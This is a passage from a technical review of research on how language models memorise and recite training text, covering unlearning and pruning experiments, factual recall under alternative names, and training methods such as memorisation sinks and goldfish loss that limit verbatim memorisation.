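Removing memorized passages from a model does not necessarily harm its general ability. The control model has the same general ability as the treatment model but lacks the inserted passages, so changing the treatment model's weights to match the control model's would remove the passages without harming that ability. Such an edit is hard to find without a control model, and for a passage learned early in ordinary training, producing a control model would mean training one almost from scratch.

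Before Huang and colleagues' work, *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) looked for memorised text in particular components of GPT-Neo 125M, another small open model. The researchers found 442 passages for which a 50-token prompt made the model produce the next 50 tokens exactly. One attention head in an early layer stood out. It attended mostly to rare words, and the researchers suggest the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking it up. In one newsletter sign-up notice, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt shortened the exact match by 45 tokens.

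Stoehr and colleagues then trained the model to make a memorised passage less likely while keeping its other continuations the same. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, those where a small change would affect this goal most, worked at least as well as changing all of them, while changing a random 0.1% did not work. This is good evidence that some weights matter much more than others for recitation. But memorisation was still spread over many layers, and the researchers struggled to remove a passage without changing other text.

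Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested the search methods in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They first trained models to memorise a new sentence using only a small, randomly chosen set of weights, so they knew where it was stored. In one version, they put the sentence into weights attached to 0.1% of the neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward blocks. When allowed to select 0.5% of neurons, the best method found more than 80% of the right ones in three of four models. The methods therefore work reasonably well when a passage has a definite location.

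The methods were less precise on text that models had memorised in ordinary training. In the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that the best method selected lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and by 14.7 points on other memorised passages. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy fell by 57.1 and 4.8 points. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

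The damage often affected related passages. Removing one postal address harmed the recall of others, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether their method was too blunt or whether the model used the same neurons for related texts. The model mostly lost other recitations, while its predictions on random text worsened only slightly. That might be acceptable to a developer who wants to stop all recitation, but not to one who wants to remove a novel and keep the Bible.

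Two of the three unlearning methods in the Stanford tests came from this work. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the target text less likely, sparse fine-tuning is Stoehr and colleagues' edit to 0.1% of the weights, and neuron pruning is Chang and colleagues' best method. The table gives the average number of tokens, out of 50, that GPT-Neo still reproduced after each:

| Method | Original prompt | Prompt starting or ending elsewhere | Prompt with similar words substituted |
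|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, altered prompts raised the share of fully recoverable passages from 22% to 56%. Pruning resisted altered prompts better, but the pruned model often wrote repetitive text in response to them. The test was demanding because the researchers tried about 1,000 altered prompts per passage and counted the best result. A determined user could do the same, so the failures matter, but they don't show that every method must fail.

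### Guessed passages and recalled passages

Researchers may have disagreed about where models store passages partly because they studied different kinds of text. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, trained image-recognition networks to classify passages using maps of a Pythia model's attention. The maps most clearly distinguished three groups: passages the model had not memorised, passages it could largely guess from the prompt, and passages it had to recall.

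The model relied on early layers for guessable passages, where it can detect repetition and simple syntax. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of Stoehr and colleagues' passages were computer code, which may explain why an early attention head stood out. For recalled passages, the model relied more on the last layers, where each token drew on the few tokens just before it. Dentan and colleagues think the model uses these short links to fill gaps between the tokens it has stored, as Huang and colleagues proposed.

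However, text that the model had not memorised relied mostly on the middle layers. If that is right, the gap-filling in recitation uses a slightly different language ability from the one the model uses for everything else. This would also explain how other researchers could reduce recitation without hurting performance by switching off attention in the last layers. The evidence is indirect because Dentan and colleagues analysed attention patterns without altering them.

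### How recitation develops during training

In September 2026, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed recitation through Pythia's training. They estimated how each part of a training update changes the loss on a passage, a measure of how badly the model predicts it:

change in loss = −‖Φ‖ · ‖*u*‖ · cos(Φ, *u*)

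In this formula, *u* is part of the update to the weights, and Φ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the update. The three factors are the passage's sensitivity to changes in the weights, the size of the update and how well the two directions line up. When the cosine is positive, the update helps the model predict the passage, and when it is negative, the update makes the model forget it. The researchers simulated these updates at saved checkpoints because the original training records were incomplete.

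The model with one billion weights began memorising very early. Passages that it would eventually recite were distinguishable from comparison passages within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the passages it would recite, and its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time. One would expect this timing if recitation and grammar share machinery, but it doesn't prove that they do.

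The researchers also compared passages that occurred more than five times in the training data with rarer ones. Updates from other text tended to undo what the model had learned of the frequent passages, particularly in the early layers, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep them. This fits Huang and colleagues' view well, because other learning could overwrite the passages only by changing weights that they depended on. The updates for rarer passages were nearly at right angles to those from other text, and the model lost much less of what it had learned of them. Rarer passages might therefore be easier to separate from general language ability, provided the count didn't miss near-copies.

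Eichin and colleagues then zeroed the weights that had contributed most to memorisation. Zeroing about two in every 100,000 internal weights stopped the one-billion-weight model from reciting any of the 64 memorised passages in the sample. The smaller edits raised the loss on comparison text by less than 0.1, which makes the correct next token at most about 10% less probable. In models of up to one billion weights, zeroing a single attention head had a similar effect, but it left six of the 64 passages intact and raised the loss by about 0.25.

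This is the strongest evidence here against the claim that removing recitation must badly damage a model. It fits the rest of the evidence if recited passages share a mechanism that the model's other abilities need much less. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) likewise reports that pruning redundant attention heads suppresses recitation in Pythia and GPT-2 XL, and other researchers have used the curvature of the loss to find weights involved in recitation. None of this makes it easy to remove one passage and keep the others. Gradient descent has also been proved to favour entangled solutions under certain assumptions.

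The edit may also have suppressed the passages without removing them. Eichin and colleagues counted a passage as memorised only if the model reproduced all 32 tokens exactly, so a single wrong token made it fail. Even before the edit, 10–20% of passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised failed this test, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. They did not report trying the altered prompts that had recovered text after other forms of unlearning. The single-head edit also did not work in models with 1.4 billion weights or more, where the mechanism may have several copies.

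## The view that separation is a matter of degree

On a more moderate view, recitation, factual recall and reasoning lie on a continuum. A model relies on weights it uses for little else when it recites a page, and on weights it uses for almost everything when it reasons. Factual recall falls in between, because a model has to learn specifically that Paris is the capital of France, much as it has to learn a page it recites, but it can state the fact in many wordings. If this view is right, developers can remove recitation with little harm to reasoning, but the model will lose some facts.

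The fullest case for the view is *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. They used the curvature of a model's loss to rank the components of its weights, deleted the lowest-ranked ones and tested what the model could still do.

### Sharp and flat directions

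At the end of training, most small changes to the weights raise the loss, but some raise it far more than others. Let *θ* stand for all the weights and *d* for a direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to them. If training has levelled off, a small step of size ε along *d* gives

L(*θ* + ε*d*) ≈ L(*θ*) + ½ε² *d*ᵀ*Hd*

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and *d*ᵀ*Hd* is the curvature along *d*. The loss rises steeply along a sharp direction and hardly changes along a flat one.

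Earlier researchers had found that the loss on a single memorised text is unusually sharp, because a small change to the weights that store it can ruin an exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over many texts, and found that memorisation was then associated with lower curvature. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each of which depends on its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the rest. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature along each of these directions is only 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of just 2 for any one passage, but every passage uses it, so its average is also 2, which is 20 times as high.

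Nobody can compute the full Hessian of a large model. A single matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. The researchers used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller matrices for each weight matrix *W*:

*F* ≈ *G* ⊗ *A*, where *A* = E[*aa*ᵀ] and *G* = E[*gg*ᵀ]

*F* is the Fisher information matrix, used here in place of the Hessian. The vector *a* holds the activations entering *W*, and *g* holds the gradients at its output, which measure how much each output affects the loss. E is an average over tokens, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of *G* by the whole matrix *A*. In the example above, *A* and *G* each have a million entries.

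The next step splits *W* into components. *A* has eigenvectors *v_j*, which are typical patterns of input, with eigenvalues *μ_j* that measure how strongly each pattern occurs. *G* has eigenvectors *u_i*, which are patterns of output, with eigenvalues *λ_i* that measure how much each pattern affects the loss. Any weight matrix is a sum over pairs of these patterns:

*W* = Σ *C_ij* *u_i* *v_j*ᵀ, with *C_ij* = *u_i*ᵀ*W* *v_j*

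Each component responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern. Its curvature is approximately *λ_i* *μ_j*, so it ranks high if its input is common and its output matters.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, using statistics from about 20 million tokens. Before changing the model, they checked whether memorised text activated the flat components more strongly than ordinary text did. At layer 22, memorised text activated the flattest half of the input patterns 23% more strongly, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly.

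They then edited the feed-forward blocks in layers 23, 24 and 25. In two of the three weight matrices in each block, they kept the highest-ranked components that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. The method needs no forget set, although the researchers used some known memorised passages to choose the layers and the threshold. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same approximation to add information to a model, confining the changes to flat directions to reduce harm to its general abilities.

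### What the edit removed

The researchers gave the model 64 tokens from each of a set of training passages and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The edit reduced exact recitation from 99.9% of these passages to 3.4%. They also tested historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings, by having the model supply the last eight tokens. Exact recitation of the quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

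They compared the curvature edit with Balanced Subnet, an unlearning method that learns from a forget set which weights to switch off. Balanced Subnet reduced recitation to 6.0% on the training passages but only to 60% on the quotations. The curvature edit evidently affected something common to many memorised texts, whereas Balanced Subnet depended more on the examples it was given. A simpler edit, which ignored curvature and ranked components by their strength within the weight matrix, did about as well as the curvature edit, with recitation at 3.0% on the training passages and 17.5% on the quotations. In a smaller model with one billion weights, the simpler edit was clearly worse than the curvature edit on the quotations.

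Altered prompts recovered some of the text, as they had in the Stanford tests of older methods. They raised the average exact match from 6.6 tokens to 13.3, less than half the increase seen with gradient ascent. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed the memories, and they expect some to return with further training.

The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees:

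| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions, answered from the weights | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

Some reasoning scores improved. Accuracy on Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not", rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. But the edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, which rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

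A word problem from the mathematics tests shows what went wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The question is how many sheep the three cities have together.

| Step | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Charleston | 4 × 20 = 80 | 4 × 20 = 80 |
| Toulouse | 2 × 80 = 160 | 2 × 80 = 160 |
| Total | 20 + 80 + 160 = 260 | 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 |

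The edited model gave the same steps in the same words but got the final sum wrong. Not every answer was this similar to the original, but the benchmarks show the same pattern. On a difficult multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics and stayed at about 26% in computer science. In a set of mostly reasoning tasks, accuracy at counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%.

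*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire's plain-language account of the work, compares this to people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables. Merullo and colleagues also consider another possible explanation, that the flat directions contain a precise mechanism for calculation that few texts require. The edit would damage such a mechanism just as it would damage a memorised table.

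### Why rare facts suffered most

The edit did not affect all facts equally. The researchers tested 26 types, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. The model's accuracy on the most common types moved by only a few points, and some did not change at all. On company chief executives, one of the rarest, it fell by 78% relative to the original. (The ordering by frequency is rough, because it came from an earlier model trained on different data.)

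This follows from the averaging. Many texts mention that Paris is in France, so the directions that help predict it contribute to the average many times. Few texts name the head of a small company, so the directions for that fact look flat across the whole sample, like those for a memorised page, even though they may be very sharp in those few texts.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, worked out a similar effect in a simple linear model. It learns from *n* examples with *r* useful features and *d* features that are pure noise, each with a variance of 1. A useful feature stands out from the noise only if its variance exceeds

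1 + √(*d* / (*n* − *r*))

With 100 noise features and *n* − *r* = 400, the threshold is 1.5. Below it, the feature's direction merges with those of the noise, so deleting the noise also deletes useful information. Bernstein and colleagues were considering mislabelled training examples rather than facts, but an obscure fact could plausibly behave like a weak feature.

Rare facts may also be weakly stored in the first place. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports that training on frequent tasks makes small models lose what they have learned about a rare task before they see another example of it. Larger models retain more.

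The ranking by curvature therefore reflects how many texts use a component, not whether the component encodes wording or content. Some wording is very common, and after the edit OLMo-2 7B still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. Given the opening words about the Dursleys, it put Privet Drive in London and then returned to J. K. Rowling's sentence. This is the opposite of what a developer worried about copyright would want, because famous passages may survive while obscure facts, which nobody owns, disappear.

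### The same fact under another name

If facts are partly tied to wording, a model should sometimes answer correctly when a question uses one name for something and wrongly when it uses another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* with RedirectQA, a dataset built from Wikipedia redirects, such as the one that sends readers who type "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. The redirects include nicknames, birth names, abbreviations and misspellings. The researchers used them to ask about 14,672 facts, changing only the name each question used for a person or thing.

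In tests of 13 models, the answers often changed between right and wrong depending on which of a person's names the question used. Pythia 12B, the largest model in its family, gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but gave "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Sometimes the less standard name led to the correct answer. The same model answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question used the name Pepillo II.

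In a preliminary test on another set of questions, Pythia 12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. That figure understates the problem, because the model was wrong both times in nearly half of the pairs, which counts as consistent. When it was right under the standard name, it was wrong under the alternative about 40% of the time.

Models were most consistent when names changed in accents, punctuation or capital letters, and much less consistent with aliases and abbreviations. Initials were especially difficult. Larger models were usually more consistent than smaller ones in the same family, though not always. The pattern was much the same when the researchers reworded the questions, so it did not depend on one template.

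Nishida and colleagues then asked whether models store a fact separately under each name. If they did, accuracy should depend on how often that name appears in the training data, and mentions under other names should not help. If all the names led equally well to one shared record, only the total number of mentions should matter. The researchers counted both in the training data of ten models and calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely accuracy follows one count after removing what the other explains. For Pythia 12B, these were:

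| Count (on a logarithmic scale) | All questions | Standard names | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions under any name | 0.142 | 0.148 | 0.146 |
| Mentions under the name in the question | 0.074 | −0.009 | 0.064 |

Mentions under other names seem to help, which counts against completely separate storage. For less standard names, the name's own frequency also matters. The researchers conclude that factual memorisation is "neither purely surface-specific nor fully surface-invariant".

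The correlations are weak, however. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The relative strength of the predictors also differs between models. In OLMo 2 32B, the largest model in this analysis, the count for the particular name was a slightly better predictor over all questions, with a correlation of 0.083 against 0.064.

Some of the failures also have a simpler explanation. A model may know about David Guetta's career but not know that Jack Back is another name for him. When the researchers asked Pythia 12B directly whether two names referred to the same entity, it scored 52%, barely better than guessing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model did no better than chance at matching spelling variants, even though its factual answers were most consistent across them. The distinction between not linking two names and not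 knowing a fact matters a good deal to anyone trying to remove personal facts, since a fact that one name no longer brings up may still be available under another.

### Changing the question

Rewording the rest of the question can also change the answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. Models often answered at least one version correctly, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models have the knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, since each paraphrase gives a model another chance to guess.

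*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) found much larger effects in a special case, when the prompt contained a false statement. The researchers told 31 models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. A model could answer from memory or repeat the false statement. According to the researchers' summary, phrasing alone could change a model's reliance on memorised knowledge by up to 80 percentage points, and their fullest comparison contains a change of 95 points. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt ended in a plain question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended in an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course".

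Qwen3-14B had the capitals stored all along. The wording determined whether it relied on its memory or on the prompt, so we can learn little from the result about how models store facts. The result does show that someone who tests a model with only one phrasing could conclude that it has forgotten something it still knows.

### Does graded sensitivity show graded storage?

Merullo and colleagues established that some abilities are more sensitive to their edit than others, but it doesn't follow that models store these abilities along a continuum. A model that kept recitation, facts and reasoning in three entirely separate sets of weights could also show a smooth gradient in sensitivity. If recitation needed very precise weights, facts fairly precise ones and reasoning only rough ones, adding the same amount of noise to all three sets would damage recitation most and reasoning least.

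Something like this happens in real models. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, damaged eight models in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or removing layers, and three were standard compression methods. On tasks with short answers, abilities failed in nearly the same order whatever the damage. The median correlation was 0.90 between kinds of random damage, and 0.875 between random damage and compression in the same model.

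The order resembles the one Merullo and colleagues found. Rare facts failed before common ones, and arithmetic became more fragile with every extra number to add. Random noise is not aimed at memorised text, so the curvature edit may have damaged these abilities partly because they are easy to damage. In an older study of ordinary pruning, *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) similarly found that shrinking a model by more than 30% significantly reduced its recall of facts, while shrinking it by 60–70% largely preserved its ability to use information in the prompt.

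The model's margin, or how much more probable the right answer was under the model than the most probable wrong one, was a good predictor of fragility. Written answers were more fragile than answers chosen from a list, and answers written twice inside a fixed template were far more fragile than either.

Exact recitation is an extremely demanding test because every token must be right. If a model had an independent 93% chance of getting each token right, it would get a one-token answer right 93% of the time, but all 48 tokens of a passage only about 3% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and the edited model's continuations usually differed from the original in most of their tokens, so the edit probably did more than cause occasional slips. Still, some of the gap between recitation and factual recall must come from answer length.

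But fragility does not explain everything. Wang and Bagci's order did not hold reliably for long answers, which include both recitation and worked arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues also measured activation before the edit, and the tasks that activated the flat components most were broadly those that the edit later impaired most. This suggests that arithmetic and memorised text use some of the same components, at least in the edited layers.

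The pattern may differ in other layers. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small image classifier to memorise 500 images of random noise. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions in its first layer, it recognised real pictures almost as well as before but gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their memorised labels. In the last layer, no cutoff separated the two kinds of image this way. For mislabelled pictures, the separation was clearer when they calculated curvature from correctly labelled examples alone. They warn that larger models may behave differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tested a related contrast in a language model and found no significant difference in how sparse its early activations were on knowledge and reasoning tasks. The sparsity measure depended heavily on how the prompt ended.

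A failed question is also weak evidence that a fact is gone. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the text that led up to it on Wikipedia. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them asking for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but did not know 25–33% of them when they answered without reasoning first. Some of this gap arises because the standard for knowing a fact is much stricter. But rare facts were stored nearly as often as common ones and were much harder to recall. Reasoning first also recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. The closed-book losses after the curvature edit could therefore include facts that the model still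 stored but could no longer recall.

To show that models store wording and facts separately, researchers would need to disrupt either one without affecting the other. *FictionalQA* (2025) provides some evidence of separation. It reports that models often learn facts from documents without memorising any of those documents word for word.

Balanced Subnet kept about 98% of OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on one set of closed-book trivia questions, compared with 83% for the curvature edit, while suppressing nearly as many of the training passages. But on the 26 types of fact, where the curvature edit lowered accuracy from 75% to 64%, Balanced Subnet lowered it far more. Stopping a model from reciting listed passages therefore need not harm every kind of factual recall, but neither method preserved factual recall in general. The model edited with Balanced Subnet also didn't put the missing passages into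 its own words, and when prompted with one, it often repeated the word "measure".

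## The view that separation must be built in during training

Researchers made all of these edits after training. Some researchers think this is too late, because ordinary training stores memorised wording in weights that the model needs for everything else. They believe a developer must change how the model learns in order to remove the wording without harming the model's other abilities.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Memorization Sinks*. They argue that ordinary training favours entanglement, and they designed a training method that avoids much of it.

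### Repeated stories and random strings

The researchers trained a model with about 344 million weights on 20,000 short, simple stories and 100 more that appeared 128 times each. For comparison, they trained another model in which the repeated texts also contained strings of random tokens. They then tried to erase the memorised material with two of the methods that Chang and colleagues had tested, which look for the neurons responsible for a passage and switch them off.

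One method, integrated gradients, removed the random strings very effectively and did little harm to the model's predictions on new stories. It was less effective on the repeated stories and did more damage. The other method, pruning, worked poorly on both kinds of text and also did more damage when the target was a story.

Huang and colleagues found that random text is usually harder to memorise than prose. It now appears to be easier to remove as well, probably because a model can't use its knowledge of grammar or stories to predict a random string and has to store it separately. Telephone numbers may therefore be easier to remove than text from novels.

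However, the comparison probably overstates the entanglement. A model trained without the repeated stories also predicted new stories less well, because it had learned from fewer examples. Forgetting the stories should therefore make a model somewhat worse at predicting new ones, which would account for some of the damage.

### Why gradient descent reuses general features

Ghosal and colleagues also proved that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can prefer entangled solutions. Their proof concerns a very simple network, with two layers and no non-linear steps, that has to memorise one text. Let *W*\* be the smallest weight matrix that fits all the other texts, and suppose that it uses *k* directions with strengths *σ₁* to *σ_k*. Let Δ be the change in output needed to memorise the extra text. The network could do this in two ways:

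- It could store all of Δ in a new direction that no other text uses. Someone could later delete that direction without affecting anything else.
- It could spread Δ over the *k* directions already in use and one new one. Undoing this would disturb the directions that the other texts need.

From a suitable starting point, gradient descent in very small steps is known to reach the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Storing Δ separately adds ‖Δ‖² to that sum. Spreading it out adds at most

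2(*σ₁* + … + *σ_k*)‖Δ‖/(*k* + 1) + ‖Δ‖²/(*k* + 1)

With three existing directions of strength 0.1 and a Δ of size 2, the separate solution adds 4 and the spread-out one adds at most 1.3. Squaring makes one large change add more than several small ones, so gradient descent doesn't converge to the separate solution.

The proof assumes that a model can memorise the text by making small adjustments to existing directions. This is roughly what "natural" text means here, and the assumption may not hold for a random string. The theorem therefore explains how entanglement could arise, but the evidence that it does arise in language models comes from the experiments.

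### Why routing the gradients failed

An obvious remedy is to decide in advance where the model will store memorised text. The researchers divided the neurons in each feed-forward block into a memorisation group and a general group. Repeated stories could change only the memorisation group's weights, and all other stories could change only the general group's. After training, the researchers switched off the memorisation group.

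The resulting model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did, even with its memorisation group switched on. Its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorisation group made its predictions worse still, and this effect grew as training continued.

The second problem is surprising, since the general neurons were never trained on the repeated stories. Ghosal and colleagues attribute it to co-adaptation. The memorisation neurons contributed to the output on every text, and the general neurons learned to produce outputs that depended on that contribution. Suppose the right output for an ordinary text is 10 and the memorisation neurons contribute 2. The general neurons will learn to supply the other 8. Removing the memorisation neurons then lowers the output to 8, whereas a model that had never seen the repeated stories would have learned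 to produce 10.

For a simplified linear network, they proved that the gap between the two outputs is at least

*N*γ(1 − γ)^*N* *c*²‖*x*‖

*N* is the number of training steps since the network last saw the memorised text, γ is the learning rate, *c* is the smallest similarity between any two texts, and *x* is the input. The bound rises with *N* at first, as the damage did in the experiment. It peaks after about 1/γ steps, so it doesn't guarantee that the gap keeps growing.

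### How memorisation sinks work

The researchers' own method lets some neurons learn from every text. In their first tests, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward block were shared and always active. The other 30% formed a pool of "memorisation sinks". Each text's identification number determined which 30% of the pool was active while the model trained on it, so a repeated story activated the same sinks each time. After training, the researchers switched off the whole pool.

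The shared neurons could also have memorised the stories, but what they learn of any one story is less stable. Eichin and colleagues also found that training on other texts partly undoes what a model has learned of a repeated passage. Suppose the model trains on one text at a time and a passage returns every 40 steps. All 39 steps in between change the shared neurons, but only about 12 change any given sink. The sinks therefore retain more of the passage, and once they predict it well, little error is left for the shared neurons to correct. The shared neurons still learn what many stories have in common, because each story reinforces it.

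The design also limits co-adaptation. Any given sink is inactive for most texts, so the shared neurons can't come to depend on it.

With the sinks switched off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories was about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, whereas an ordinary model's loss on them was close to zero. Switching off the sinks therefore removed much of the memorisation, but not all of it.

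Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million weights on one billion tokens, and models with 1.7 billion weights on two billion tokens. Most of the data was general text, with 5,000 stories mixed in repeatedly. In ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Removing the sinks closed at least half of this gap. The models also predicted new stories at least as well as models that had seen each story only once, so they kept much of the benefit of the repetition.

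Closing half the gap in loss could be enough to stop recitation. Suppose the loss is 2 on a new story and 0.01 on a memorised one. The halfway loss, about 1, corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for each correct token, compared with 99% before removal and 14% for a new story. At 37% each, a model would almost never produce 50 correct tokens in a row. However, some stretches may still be fully memorised even if the average loss is about 1, and the researchers did not try to extract the stories with adversarial prompts.

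The main practical difficulty is identifying repeated text. The method still worked when identification numbers were inconsistent in up to 10% of cases, but at 50% it isolated memorised text much less well. In the larger experiments, the researchers calculated each number from the document's exact tokens, so a news story reprinted under a new headline would get a different number. This matters because many recited passages that look rare have near-copies elsewhere in the data, as Huang and colleagues found.

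Texts also share sinks, because there are far fewer sinks than texts. Switching off the whole pool reduces recitation in general, but switching off the sinks for one novel would affect other texts too. The method also doesn't distinguish a document's wording from its facts. If a fact appears only in one document that is repeated often, the sinks might store the fact along with the sentences. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text but didn't measure which facts they kept.

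### Leaving tokens out of the loss

An older method, goldfish loss, doesn't require anyone to identify repeated documents. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed excluding some tokens from the loss, so that the model reads them but never trains to predict them. For a passage of *L* tokens, the model minimises

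−(1/|*G*|) Σ *G_i* log *P*(*x_i* | *x*_<*i*)

*G_i* is 0 if token *i* is excluded and 1 if it is included, |*G*| is the number of included tokens, and *P* is the probability the model gives the correct token based on all the tokens before it. With *k* = 4, about a quarter of tokens are excluded. When the model is later reproducing the passage, it has to guess each excluded token, and one wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original text.

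Suppose that an ordinary model has memorised a passage so well that it gives each correct token a probability of 99.9%. It will recite 256 tokens perfectly about 77% of the time, since 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.77. Now suppose that training skipped every third token, and that the model can guess the skipped tokens 95% of the time from its general knowledge of English. The probability of a perfect recitation falls to

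0.999¹⁷¹ × 0.95⁸⁵ ≈ 0.01

For a passage of only 16 tokens, the same figures give 98% for the ordinary model and 75% for the goldfish model, so the method protects pages much better than phrases. It also gives limited protection to a telephone number. If each digit is one token and training skips two of the ten, the model may store the other eight and then have a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the missing two.

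The same tokens must be skipped each time a passage reappears, or the model will learn from one copy what was skipped in another. Hans and colleagues therefore use the 13 tokens before each token to determine whether to skip it. They point out that if they used only seven, a model might never learn the last word of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". Near-copies remain a weakness, because a small change in wording can change which tokens are skipped.

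In a deliberately extreme test, the researchers trained a model with seven billion weights for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of the articles verbatim after ordinary training and none after goldfish training. In a more realistic test, they used goldfish training on a smaller model, with 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each among 20 billion tokens of text. This model was about as able to reproduce the passages as one that had never been trained on them.

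The goldfish models did about as well as ordinary ones on general benchmarks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, training on the Wikipedia passages improved the goldfish models as much as the ordinary one. This is good evidence that a model can benefit from a text without being able to recite it. However, BoolQ questions normally come with a passage to read, so the models may have got better at reading encyclopaedia articles rather than learning more facts.

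This method requires extra training. With *k* = 4, a model must process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. The model also retains other traces of the text. Using one statistical test, the researchers could still identify more than 60% of the training passages with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

Goldfish loss has since worked on larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that skipping 2% of tokens prevented verbatim memorisation in models with up to eight billion weights, without lowering their benchmark scores. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), researchers skipped half the tokens while further training models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Exact recitation fell to about the level for text not used in that training. It rose slightly in the larger model as training went on, probably because that model had already memorised some of the skipped Wikipedia tokens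 during its original training, which goldfish loss can't undo.

### The form in which a model learns a fact

Developers can also change the training text. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) tested whether the way a text presents a fact affects how easily a model can unlearn it. They fine-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, on facts about invented people, such as the name of Reid Perry's father. They trained some models on one wording of each fact and others on three. They then used existing unlearning methods to remove some facts while trying to keep the rest.

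Unlearning worked better overall when every fact had three wordings. It was harder when only the facts to be removed had several wordings, and easier when only the facts to be kept did. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more structured way, though they did not examine the models' internals to check.

The arrangement of facts in a passage mattered more. Each method was scored on how many unwanted facts it removed and how many other facts it kept, and a score of 0.5 meant that it removed both kinds at about the same rate. Scores were generally around 0.6 or higher when each training text contained a single fact. They fell to nearly 0.5 in almost every test when a paragraph combined several facts, such as that Richard Perry was born in 1956 in Maryland, works as an airline pilot, is married to Parker Ross and has four sons. Removing his birthplace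 tended to remove his job as well. Unlearning was easier when each fact had its own sentence, or when everything in a paragraph was removed at once.

Real biographies are much more like that paragraph than like lists of separate sentences. A developer could rewrite them, but would need to guess which facts someone might later ask to remove. Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so the effect may differ for facts a model learns in its original training.

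### Isolating a subject

Memorisation sinks and goldfish loss deal with particular passages, so they suit copyright much better than hazardous knowledge. To isolate a subject, a method has to group texts by topic, so that everything a model learns about virology, in any wording, is stored in the same part of the model.

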